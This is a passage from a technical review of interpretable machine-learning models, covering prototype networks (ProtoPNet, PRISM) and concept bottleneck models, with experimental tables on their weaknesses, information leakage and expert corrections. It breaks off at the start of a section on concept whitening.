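The researchers display a match by enlarging the grid of similarities to the size of the photograph and drawing a box around the highest values. The comparison can also separate species that look alike. For example, a clay-coloured sparrow had a similarity of 3.954 to a head of its own species and 1.447 to the head of a Brewer's sparrow.

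These scores are the quantities from which the network computes its answer, so the explanation does not depend on a separate post-hoc method. The effect on accuracy varied with the underlying network. The table gives accuracy in percent on CUB pictures cropped to the bird:

| Underlying network | Unconstrained | ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6 | 76.1 |
| VGG-19 | 75.1 | 78.0 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3 | 79.2 |
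| ResNet-152 | 81.5 | 78.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5 | 80.2 |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2 | 80.1 |

Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but a reader then has to consider 30 prototypes per species instead of 10.

### Similar to the network, similar to people

Projection guarantees that a prototype is the feature vector of a real patch, but people may not see the same resemblance as the network. ProtoPNet compares feature vectors from an ordinary convolutional network, and people cannot read those vectors. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) that ProtoPNet is interpretable only if two patches look similar to people exactly when the network scores them as similar. They tested both directions of this condition.

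In the first test, they tried to make the network find a resemblance that people could not see. They took a correctly classified image of a bird and a prototype that matched it in a sensible place, such as the head. They then changed the pixels by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255 to move the best match elsewhere. In one example, the network still predicted the right species but matched a head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than it had given the real head.

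To measure how often this worked, they tried to move each of the five best-matching prototypes in 200 pictures. They succeeded with at least one prototype in 99.5% of pictures for a ProtoPNet based on ResNet-18, and in 93.0% for one based on ResNet-34. Training on deliberately altered pictures reduced these rates to 34% and 27%. But it lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 75.8% to 56.3% for the ResNet-18 model and from 79.6% to 58.8% for the ResNet-34 model.

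The second test used JPEG compression, which leaves faint traces that people barely notice. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training pictures of 100 randomly chosen species and left those of the other 100 alone. This could happen by accident if the pictures came from different sources. They then tested the networks on pictures with the same species compressed, and again on the original pictures. As a repair, they trained new networks in which every picture had a 50% chance of compression, whatever its species. Accuracy is in percent:

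| Underlying network | Half the species compressed in training: same in test | Original test pictures | Random compression in training: half the species compressed in test | Original test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2 | 44.8 | 74.7 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1 | 46.1 | 76.6 | 77.7 |
| VGG-19 | 81.1 | 49.6 | 74.6 | 76.3 |

The first networks had evidently learned to use compression as a clue to the species. This was not visible in their explanations, which still consisted of boxes around parts of birds. Random compression mostly fixed the problem, though changing the compression still changed the similarity scores somewhat.

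The JPEG result matters more in practice. Carefully designed noise can mislead most neural networks, but it rarely occurs by chance. Hospitals, by contrast, often have scanners that leave different traces in their images. The repair works only for disturbances the designer has anticipated. Hoffmann and colleagues call for caution but do not dispute that prototypes are often useful.

### Pixels outside the box

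The box around a match can mislead because a patch vector comes from a late layer of the network and can depend on pixels far outside the patch. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, altered only the pixels outside the box and measured how much the match changed. In one example, the similarity fell by 75%. A prototype may therefore encode some of the surroundings of its training patch as well as the patch itself.

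Their fix runs each training image through the network twice, once whole and once with everything outside the matched region hidden, and penalises differences between the two similarity maps. They also hide random rectangles during training to make the prototypes depend on smaller areas.

### Birds recognised by car parts

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, tested how much the content of the prototypes matters. They used ProtoViT, a later prototype network built on a vision transformer, and trained it to recognise the CUB birds. They then replaced each prototype with the most similar patch from photographs of cars, and retrained the final layer. For comparison, they did the same with birds of species that are not in CUB. Accuracy is again in percent:

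| Underlying network | Original prototypes | Birds of other species | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5 | 79.7 | 77.8 |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 84.2 | 83.6 |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2 | 85.6 | 85.7 |

The best network lost only 1.5 points when its explanations consisted of car parts. It satisfied the projection constraint because each prototype was still the vector of a real patch. In the DeiT-Small version, a bird's eye matched a car headlight with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4, and black wings matched black car doors.

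The experiment shows that high accuracy is no evidence that the resemblances make sense, though it does not prove that ordinary bird prototypes are misleading. Baniecki and Biecek add that a plausible pair of patches is also weak evidence, because people tend to look for a resemblance once told there is one. When the network matches one bird's head to another, it may be responding to the colour, which a car part could also have.

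### Repairs and new measurements

One early response, *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020), adds a post-hoc method that explains the prototypes of a trained ProtoPNet. The method can make a prototype less ambiguous, but it brings back the separate explanation that ProtoPNet was supposed to make unnecessary.

Another approach changes what the network learns to treat as similar. PIP-Net, which Baniecki and Biecek also examined, is trained to give similar feature vectors to two altered versions of each picture. People would still recognise both versions as the same bird, so this training brings the network's measure of similarity closer to human judgement, at least for the alterations used. PIP-Net has no projection step, so the car experiment does not apply to it.

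Researchers also began to measure whether prototypes correspond to body parts. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) introduced two scores based on part labels such as those in CUB. Consistency is the share of prototypes that mark the same part in different pictures, and stability is the share that mark the same part with or without added noise. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) improved on earlier methods by 3.8 to 9.4 percentage points in consistency and by 11 to 23.7 points in stability, depending on the underlying network. A prototype with perfect scores can still be hard to interpret, because people who see that it always marks the head do not know whether it responds to the head's shape, its colour or the compression of the file.

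*Engram Memory Network* (2026) tries to measure directly how closely prototypes resemble the input. Asking people to judge every pair of pictures was not feasible, so the paper uses LPIPS and DISTS, two automatic measures designed to agree with human judgements of similarity. By these measures, its prototypes resembled the input about 17% more closely than those of the best earlier method. The result depends on how well the measures match human judgement.

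The original design remains influential. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) still projects every prototype onto a training patch of its class. *OPAL* (2026) notes that recent methods tie prototypes to consistent object parts but require more complicated training. One needs two separate training stages and two extra losses, and another depends on a separate network to find the parts.

### Concepts defined by example patches

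ProtoPNet's prototypes have pictures but no names. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, give them both. Their model requires concept labels for training and works as follows:

1. A segmentation network cuts the picture into parts, such as the hair and lips of a face, and hides everything else.
2. The model compares each part with all prototypes and converts the similarities into probabilities that add up to 1.
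3. Every prototype has its own probability for each concept, such as "blond hair". The model averages these, using the probabilities from step 2 as weights, and rounds the result to yes or no.
4. A final network predicts the answer from these yes-or-no concepts alone.

Suppose a part matches three prototypes with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their probabilities for "blond hair" are 0.9, 0.1 and 0. The weighted average is 0.63 + 0.02 + 0 = 0.65, which rounds to 1, so the model labels the hair blond. Rounding prevents one form of leakage, in which the exact value, 0.65, carries extra information to the final network. Hiding the rest of the picture prevents pixels outside a part from affecting its concepts, except through the segmentation network's choice of boundary.

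Halfway through training, the model replaces each prototype with the most similar part of a training picture. It always computes the prototype's vector from that picture, so the prototype cannot contain anything missing from it.

People can inspect the result as a table, with a picture and a list of concepts in each row, and correct any errors. Colamonaco and colleagues tested this on coloured handwritten digits by mislabelling 30% of the 3s as 1s and 30% of the 4s as 8s. Deleting the faulty prototypes after training raised concept accuracy on correctly labelled test pictures from 92.9% to 96.9%. Correcting the prototypes' concepts instead raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%.

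The next table compares the model with an unconstrained network and an ordinary concept bottleneck. Where there are two numbers, the first is concept accuracy and the second is accuracy on the final task, both in percent.

| Data | Unconstrained | Concept bottleneck | Prototype-grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 99.2 | 99.2 / 99.6 | 99.2 / 99.7 |
| Faces | 84.7 | 81.3 / 84.0 | 78.5 / 83.0 |
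| CUB birds | 64.5 | 89.9 / 63.6 | 90.0 / 63.4 |

The extra constraint reduced accuracy only slightly, but the result on the CUB bird dataset is less relevant than it seems. The researchers treated each whole photograph as a single part and trained on feature vectors from an already trained ResNet-18 instead of on pixels. This version cannot show which part of the bird supports a concept, and its prototypes can contain anything that ResNet-18 encodes.

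The table defines "blond hair" as anything that looks like one of several pictures, but that resemblance is still measured by a learned network. Part of the training loss favours prototypes whose pixels resemble the input, which should bring the network's matches closer to human judgement. Colamonaco and colleagues did not repeat the noise and compression tests, so the size of this effect is unknown. People can also check only so much. More prototypes make the model more accurate but the table longer, and the bird version has 350.

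### Predicting text from prototypes

Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, adapted the idea to text. Their model, PRISM, is a transformer with a different final step. In an ordinary language model, a matrix $W$ turns the last layer's vector $z$ into a score for every possible next token. PRISM first compares $z$ with thousands of prototypes, keeps the few that point in the most similar direction, and splits $z$ into a weighted sum of these prototypes and a remainder $r$. The token scores then split in the same way:

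$$Wz = Wr + \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{active}} a_i\,(W p_i)$$

The similarity $a_i$ is never negative, and $Wp_i$ is a fixed list of the tokens that prototype $i$ makes more or less likely. A direct copy of ProtoPNet would instead need a separate weight for every pair of token and prototype, or over 800 million weights for 16,384 prototypes and the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. PRISM adds only 26 million weights to a model with 1.6 billion.

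One prototype network was trained on simple children's stories. In one example, it had to continue a sentence about a boy who learns that broken things "can be fixed with a little". One active prototype favoured "bit", another favoured "help" and "work", and a third favoured "love", "care" and "effort". People can see how much each prototype added to each word's score.

PRISM uses two clustering penalties instead of projection. One pulls each prototype towards some training position, and the other pulls each position towards some prototype. Ley and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to tie a prototype to a single position in a text, because that position has only one actual next token but stands for many possible ones. In the stories model, the penalties raised the average similarity between a prototype and its nearest text position from 0.18 to 0.99, while the prediction loss rose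 only from 1.244 to 1.251. Before a mention of a birthday cake, the most important prototype changed from one that favoured "tiger", "gorilla" and "child" to one that favoured "cake", "pastry" and "batter". Because the penalties are soft constraints, a PRISM prototype is close to real examples but is not itself one.

The remainder $r$ is a side channel. Removing it from the stories model raised the loss by 0.64, while removing the prototypes raised it by 8.08. Most of the prediction therefore passes through the prototypes, but an explanation that lists only the prototypes is incomplete.

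On seven standard benchmarks, PRISM models with 124 to 760 million parameters averaged 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points below matching ordinary models. At 1.6 billion parameters, both models scored 48.9% when trained on one collection of text. When trained on another, PRISM scored 47.3% and the ordinary model 49.7%, and PRISM needed five times as much text to catch up.

People can also change the model's behaviour by reducing the contributions of particular prototypes. Ley and colleagues used keywords to find 86 prototypes associated with sexual content and subtracted their contributions while the model wrote. Another language model rated the sexual content on a scale from 0 to 2. Across 50,000 pairs of texts, the average rating fell from 0.67 to 0.15, while the same model's rating of text quality hardly changed. This is good evidence that the prototypes affect the output in the way their token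 lists suggest.

The prototypes' names are less reliable. A language model wrote them after training, from each prototype's top tokens and nearest training passages. It named one prototype "psychological concepts" because the prototype favours words such as "purpose", "belonging" and "ownership". But both of the passages that Ley and colleagues quote for it end in "a sense of", so the prototype may be responding to that phrase rather than to psychology. PRISM also explains only the last step of the computation, because the layers below, which determine the active prototypes, are those of an ordinary transformer.

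## Concept bottleneck models: predictions made from labelled concepts

The designers of a concept bottleneck model choose a list of concepts, such as "striped chest", before training, and people label the training pictures with them. The network predicts these concepts from a picture and then predicts the animal's species from the concepts alone. Researchers were building such models for faces and animals by 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea with a simple way to turn an ordinary network into a bottleneck model.

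### Two networks and two losses

The model's concept encoder $g$ turns a picture $x$ into a list of concept values, $\hat{c} = g(x)$, and its label predictor $f$ turns this list into the output, $\hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$. To convert an existing network, a designer resizes one of its layers to have one unit per concept and adds a loss that compares each unit's output with its concept label. The model needs concept labels only during training.

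Koh and colleagues compare three ways to train the two parts:

- Independent training fits the encoder to the concept labels and, separately, fits the predictor to the true concepts. In use, the predictor has to work with the encoder's imperfect values, which it never saw in training.
- Sequential training fits the encoder first and then fits the predictor to the encoder's values, so the predictor can adapt to the encoder's errors.
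- Joint training fits both parts at once, so the encoder can also adjust its concept values to help predict the species.

The loss for joint training is

$$L = L_{\text{task}}\big(f(g(x)),\, y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{\text{concept}}\big(g_j(x),\, c_j\big)$$

where $y$ is the true species and $c_j$ the true value of concept $j$. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network that ignores the concept labels. A very large $\lambda$ has much the same effect as sequential training.

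### Accuracy on knees and birds

Koh and colleagues tested the models on two tasks. One used 36,369 knee X-rays, from which the model predicted the severity of osteoarthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. Radiologists had graded each X-ray for the ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The other task was to identify the species of the CUB birds, using 112 of the dataset's attributes as concepts. Because the attribute labels are noisy, Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If more than half of the crows in the data were labelled as having black wings, they gave every crow that label.

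The table gives the root mean square error, a measure of the typical error, for the X-rays and the percentage of wrong answers for the birds.

| Model | Knee grade | Knee concepts | Bird species | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

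The ordinary network has no concept layer, so its concept errors are those of probes trained on its activations. These errors are much higher, which suggests that training a network on the concepts works better than looking for them afterwards.

On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model needed about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. On the birds, the bottleneck models had error rates 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points higher than the ordinary network's. This gap understates how much the bottleneck itself reduces accuracy, because the ordinary network had no concept labels. When Koh and colleagues trained an ordinary network to predict the concepts as a side task, its error fell to 16.2%.

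The bottleneck helped when the backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test images, compared with 48.2% for the joint model. Several species share a concept such as "black wing", so in training the concept appeared against several backgrounds and was less closely tied to any one of them than a species was.

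### Correcting a striped chest

A user who notices a wrong concept value can correct it, and the predictor then recomputes the output. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), which also tested such models with users, illustrates this with two similar birds, Le Conte's sparrow and the Savannah sparrow. The encoder misses a striped chest, so the model names the wrong species. When the user marks the chest as striped, the model names the right one.

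The table shows such a case with four of their concepts and invented numbers. The predictor multiplies each value by a weight and adds the results. It predicts Savannah sparrow if the total is positive and Le Conte's sparrow if it is negative.

| Concept | Weight | Predicted value | Contribution | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| striped chest | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 2.40 |
| white throat | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
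| warm-coloured eyebrow | −1.6 | 0.5 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| warm-coloured chest | −1.3 | 0.1 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| constant | | | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Total | | | −0.38 | 1.78 |

Before the correction, the model gives the Savannah sparrow a probability of 41%, so it predicts Le Conte's sparrow. Raising "striped chest" from 0.1 to 1 adds 2.4 × 0.9 = 2.16 to the total, and the probability rises to 86%.

One of Madsen and colleagues' requirements is that an explanation let users predict what happens when someone changes a variable. A bottleneck with a linear predictor fully meets this requirement because the user can calculate the effect in advance.

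### How much corrections help

Koh and colleagues simulated an expert by replacing predicted concept values with the labels in the dataset. On the X-rays, correcting just two concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird models also became substantially more accurate, but only after the simulated expert had corrected several groups of related concepts, such as all the wing colours. It chose these groups at random, so many corrections were probably irrelevant, but unlike real experts it never made a mistake.

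The benefit of correcting concepts depended on the training method. With all ten knee concepts corrected, the independent model was the most accurate, because its predictor had learned from true concept values. Without corrections, it was slightly less accurate than the others. In a joint knee model with $\lambda$ set to only 0.01, corrections slightly increased the error.

Corrections helped less when Koh and colleagues replaced the knee model's three-layer predictor with a linear one, and they did not know why. The two models had been about equally accurate before any corrections.

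### Information hidden in a concept's value

Corrections can fail because a concept's value may contain more than the concept. Suppose two species of sparrow, A and B, both have striped chests. The encoder gives "striped chest" a value of 0.7 for species A and 0.9 for species B. Both values count as "present", so the concept itself cannot distinguish the two birds. But a linear predictor can compute

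$$10\,(\hat{c} - 0.8)$$

which is −1 for species A and +1 for species B. If positive totals mean species B, the predictor always picks the right bird. If the model rounds both values to 1 first, the species get the same total and the signal disappears.

Such leakage lowers the total loss in joint training. If the two species are equally common and nothing else separates them, leakage reduces the best possible task loss from 0.69 to 0.31. Scoring species A at 0.7 instead of 0.9 raises the average concept loss by 0.13. Koh and colleagues used a $\lambda$ of 0.01 for their joint bird model, and at that weight the increase adds about 0.001 to the total loss.

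Leakage also explains how correcting a concept to its true value can make the prediction wrong. An expert confirms that a bird of species A has a striped chest and sets the value to 1. The total rises from −1 to +2, and the model now predicts species B.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information that the predicted values $\hat{c}$ provide about the label beyond what the true concepts $c$ provide:

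$$I(y;\hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$$

Here $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the label. In the example, the true concept leaves one bit of uncertainty because the two species are equally likely. The predicted value removes that uncertainty, so the leakage is one bit.

### Leakage in trained networks

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) looked for leakage by training knee models with only one concept in the bottleneck. They compared each model with a predictor that received the concept's true value. The table gives the error in the knee grade for three of the ten concepts, and for all ten together.

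| Concepts in the bottleneck | Joint | Sequential | Independent | True values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Concept 7 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Concept 10 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| All ten | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.16 |

A joint model that used only concept 10 was almost as accurate as one that used all ten concepts, and far more accurate than predictions from the true value of concept 10 can be. Its single concept unit must therefore have carried a lot of other information about the knee. The errors of the sequential and independent models were much closer to those of predictions made from the true values.

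Margeloiu and colleagues also used post-hoc maps to see which pixels affected each bird concept. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the legs. This evidence is weaker because, as Margeloiu and colleagues acknowledge, such maps can be unreliable. The labels may also partly explain these results. After the majority vote, every bird of a species has the same leg colour in the data, even if its legs are hidden, so training rewards a network for inferring the colour from the rest of the bird.

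Sequential training can leak too, even though the encoder learns the concepts without the task labels. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Their task was to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, and the only two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed all 4s and 5s from the data, so both concepts were always false. A predictor given only the true concept values would be right 50% of the time, but the sequential model was right 69% of the time.

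This is possible because a concept's probability depends on how close the picture is to the encoder's boundary for that concept. Some digits look more like a 4 than others, and the predictor can learn which degrees of resemblance go with odd digits. The encoder can pass on this information even if nothing in the training encourages it.

Leakage was worse when an important concept was missing. In another test, the right answer was "yes" if at least two of three unrelated concepts were true, but the bottleneck included only two of the three. Mahinpei and colleagues measured the AUC, the chance that a model scores a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. It was 0.875 for a network given the true values of the two concepts and 0.999 for a jointly trained bottleneck. The bottleneck's two units had evidently encoded much of the third concept. Adding an unlabelled unit did not fix this,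 because the unit did not reliably learn the missing concept and sometimes carried information about the other two.

### Yes-or-no concepts

The most direct remedy is to give the predictor only yes-or-no values, known as hard concepts. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts were designed to be useless for the task. A bottleneck model was still highly accurate with ordinary, soft concept values, but its accuracy fell to about 50%, as it should, when the values were rounded.

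Hard concepts can also discard useful information. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain that models with hard concepts tend to be less accurate because the list of concepts may be incomplete and because the encoder usually predicts each concept separately. Suppose a blurred picture shows an animal with either fur or scales, each with a probability of 50%. An encoder that predicts the two separately gives a 25% chance that the animal has both and a 25% chance that it has neither.

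Havasi and colleagues therefore use an autoregressive encoder, which predicts the concepts one after another and takes the earlier answers into account:

$$p(c \mid x) = \prod_{k} p(c_k \mid x,\, c_1, \dots, c_{k-1})$$

If the model has already chosen "fur", it can rule out "scales". It draws 200 lists of concepts in this way and averages the resulting predictions. When a person corrects a concept, the model gives less weight to lists that make the corrected value unlikely, so a correction can also change concepts that come earlier in the order.

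The table shows their results on CUB, in percent. The concept column gives the share of pictures for which the model gets all 112 concepts right.

| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1 | 72.8 |
| Soft, sequential | 46.1 | 73.9 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1 | 82.1 |
| Hard | 68.0 | 79.5 |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4 | 81.7 |

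The joint model with $\lambda$ at 0.01 almost never got every concept right but still named the species correctly in 82.1% of pictures. This is consistent with the average concept error of 3.1% that Koh and colleagues reported for the same $\lambda$. An error of 3.1% means an average of three or four wrong concepts per picture, so nearly every picture has at least one.

The autoregressive model was within one point of the best soft model and much better at predicting the concepts. It also responded best to corrections, which quickly made the soft sequential and joint models worse. But the comparison probably favours the hard models somewhat. The soft independent and hard models train their encoders on the same objective, but on CUB the hard model trained for 150 passes through the data and the soft one for only 60. In a second task, predicting a warning score from hospital records, both trained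 for 20 passes and had the same concept accuracy, 38.7%.

The remedy also takes more computation. Based on Havasi and colleagues' timings, training on CUB took about 53 minutes for a soft model, 2.1 hours for a hard one and 4.6 hours for the autoregressive one.

Hard concepts reduce leakage but may not eliminate it. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about handwritten digits. Ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 possible combinations, which can separate many kinds of picture.

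A similar difficulty arises in *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026), which has an existing AI model describe each picture in several captions, deletes any species names, and trains a classifier to identify the bird from the text. The paper calls this free of leakage by construction, because the classifier never receives the picture and cannot influence the captions. But the captions might still carry hidden information, because if the captioning model recognises the species, this may affect which features it mentions and how it words them.

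### Side channels and concept vectors

Even perfect concept predictions are not enough if the list of concepts is incomplete. For example, two sparrows may differ only in tail shape, which no concept on the list describes. A side channel can supply the missing information, but Koh and colleagues warned that it makes corrections unreliable. If the side channel also carries information about chest stripes, correcting the "striped chest" concept changes only part of the stripe information the model uses.

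Havasi and colleagues added a side channel of up to 100 unlabelled yes-or-no values. Their model learned to predict the species from these values and the true concepts, so repeating information from the concepts in the side channel would have done little to improve its predictions. When they left out some of the concepts in training, the side channel made up for the lost accuracy. Corrections remained effective, although on CUB the first one or two helped less than in a model with the full list of concepts.

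They also measured how complete a list of concepts is:

$$C = \frac{I(y;\, c)}{I(y;\, c, x)}$$

A score of 0.8 means that the concepts provide 80% of the information about the label that the concepts and the picture provide together. A small extra network can estimate the side channel's values from the concepts alone, so users can also get a less accurate prediction based only on named concepts.

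Another approach is to remove concept information from the side channel. Gao and colleagues describe a language model, CB-LLM, that does this with adversarial training. One network is trained to recover the concepts from the side channel, and the model is trained to prevent this.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, put the extra information inside the concepts instead. For each concept $i$, the model computes two vectors from the picture, $c_i^{+}$ for "present" and $c_i^{-}$ for "absent", and mixes them according to the concept's predicted probability $\hat{p}_i$:

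$$\hat{c}_i = \hat{p}_i\, c_i^{+} + (1 - \hat{p}_i)\, c_i^{-}$$

If the model gives "striped chest" a probability of 0.1, the predictor receives a mixture of 10% of the "present" vector and 90% of the "absent" vector. An expert who sees stripes sets the probability to 1, so the predictor receives the whole "present" vector. A technique called RandInt makes such corrections at random during training so that the predictor learns to respond to them.

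Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that these models are at least competitive with ordinary networks in accuracy and gain more from corrections than standard bottlenecks do. But the meaning of a concept is less clear. Because both vectors depend on the picture, the "present" vector for "striped chest" can differ between two striped birds and so help tell them apart. The values 0.7 and 0.9 did the same in the earlier example, but a vector can hold much more information, and the user sees only the probability.

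### Pictures unlike the training data

Extra information is riskier when a picture differs from those in training. Once an expert has corrected every concept in a plain bottleneck, a noisy photograph gives the same answer as a clear one, because the corrected values do not depend on the picture. But the corrected vectors in a concept embedding model still do. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) found that even random noise made such a model significantly less accurate after all concepts had been corrected. They call this leakage poisoning, and observed similar problems in other models that let information bypass the concepts.

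Their remedy, MixCEM, splits each vector into a constant part, $\bar{c}_i$, and a part that depends on the picture, $r_i(x)$:

$$c_i^{\pm} = \bar{c}_i^{\,\pm} + \big(1 - H(\hat{p}_i)\big)\, r_i^{\pm}(x)$$

Here $H$ is the uncertainty of the concept prediction in bits. The model uses 92% of the picture-dependent part at a probability of 0.99, 53% at 0.9, and none at 0.5. The encoder tends to be uncertain about strange pictures, so a correction there mostly replaces one constant vector with another, much as in a plain bottleneck.

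The MixCEM paper reports improved accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, with and without corrections. The method depends on the encoder being less certain about unfamiliar pictures, as it was for the noisy bird pictures examined in the paper. If the encoder is confidently wrong, as neural networks can be, the harmful information would still get through. To reduce this risk, the method adjusts the concept probabilities after training to match the model's real uncertainty more closely.

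### The case for some leakage

By 2026, concept bottleneck models were varied enough for Knab, Steinmann and colleagues to publish a survey and roadmap, which *AnyBottle* (2026) cites. Researchers still disagree about leakage, though most have treated it as a fault because a high value for "fur" could mean either that the animal is furry or that the model has recognised a cat.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that this view makes the models impractical. Real concept lists are almost always incomplete, so a model without leakage must ignore useful information in the picture. He trained models on CUB with 22 concepts. An independent bottleneck identified the species correctly in 47.6% of pictures. A model with 500 extra unlabelled units reached 73.3%, predicted the concepts about equally well and gained more from corrections overall.

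This required an additional loss, the task loss after replacing every predicted concept with its true value:

$$L_{\text{int}} = L_{\text{task}}\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)$$

It forces the unlabelled units to supply whatever the true concepts lack, and the predictor to work with true concept values. Without it, the same kind of model hardly responded to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions, sufficiency and localisation. Sufficiency means the extra part contains all the information about the label that the concepts lack. Localisation means the information from each concept stays in the part of the model that a correction changes.

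He also compared how the two models used the concepts. For each species, he listed the five units with the largest weights. On average, the model with 500 extra units shared 4.3 of these five with the independent bottleneck, almost as many as two independent bottlenecks shared with each other (4.5). Without the additional loss, the overlap was 2.0. He concludes that if people consider the independent bottleneck interpretable, they should accept the leaky model too.

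The comparison shows that the named concepts still matter, but not how much of the prediction they explain, because five hundred small weights can add up to more than five large ones. The accuracy gap of 26 points suggests that many correct answers depend on the unlabelled units, so a list of concepts leaves out much of the reason for those answers. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that when concepts are missing, a bottleneck without leakage cannot fully explain the species either. But such a bottleneck does fully explain its own prediction, even when the prediction is wrong. For a doctor who has to justify a decision, a full explanation of the prediction could matter more than accuracy.

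Part of the disagreement is about what "leakage" means. Espinosa Zarlenga counts a side channel as leakage, and the 500 units are a side channel. They make the explanation incomplete, but "striped chest" can keep its meaning. If the value of "striped chest" itself encodes the species, however, the explanation is misleading. The argument that leakage can be benign is much stronger for a separate side channel whose contribution users can see.

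### Corrections that make predictions worse

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that benign leakage does not make corrections safe. Correcting a concept can increase the error by any amount, even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes.

Correcting a concept can make the prediction worse. Suppose a bone spur adds 1 to the grade of a knee, but the encoder often misses spurs in blurred X-rays, and the side channel has learned to add 1 for such pictures. The model then gives the right grade even when it misses a spur. If a radiologist marks the missed spur as present, the model adds 1 twice and the grade is too high.

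The experiments challenge Espinosa Zarlenga's position more than the proof does. He had already written that his two conditions could not guarantee useful corrections, because whether corrections help also depends on the predictor, and he co-wrote the new paper. The experiments, however, concern the additional loss he recommended, which trains the model for the case in which someone has corrected every concept, while real users usually correct only a few.

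Verghese and colleagues trained models with side channels on 80 different sets of 50 CUB concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With $L_{\text{int}}$, correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the average loss. But in 91.2% of the orders, the loss was at some point higher than with no corrections. Corrections were harmful more often when the concepts explained less of the task.

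They therefore added a penalty for every correction that increases the loss:

$$L_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(0,\; \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S\big)\Big]$$

Here $\ell_S$ is the task loss after correcting the concepts in the set $S$, and $i$ is the next concept to correct. This is a monotonicity constraint on corrections instead of on inputs, since correcting another concept should never make the prediction worse. With 50 concepts there are about $10^{15}$ possible sets, so training uses only a few, chosen at random. The penalty changes only the side channel and the predictor, so the model cannot lower it by distorting its concept values.

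Adding the penalty reduced the share of orders with a harmful stage from 91.2% to 51.4%, and the average size of the worst increase in loss from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy hardly changed, at 78.1% compared with 78.2%. The average harm was small even before the penalty, but averaging over all test pictures can hide large errors on individual birds. The orders were random, whereas an expert would probably start with the concepts that look most clearly wrong. Verghese and colleagues leave corrections chosen in such ways to future work.

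## Concept whitening: one axis of a layer for each concept

A concept bottleneck needs concept labels for its training pictures and lets nothing else through unless the designer adds a side channel. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, relax both requirements. They replace one layer of an ordinary image network with a layer that reserves an axis for each concept, and leave the other axes free. (Zhi Chen is not the Chen who led the work on ProtoPNet, though Rudin took part in both.)

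The axes are those of the layer's activation space, where each picture is a point and each unit supplies one coordinate. Concept whitening replaces a batch normalisation layer, a standard component that shifts and scales each unit's activations to have mean zero and variance one. It also removes correlations between units, which batch normalisation ignores, and then rotates the space so that examples of each concept activate one chosen axis as strongly as possible.

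### Whitening and rotation

Let each column of the matrix $Z$ hold the layer's activations for one example. Whitening computes

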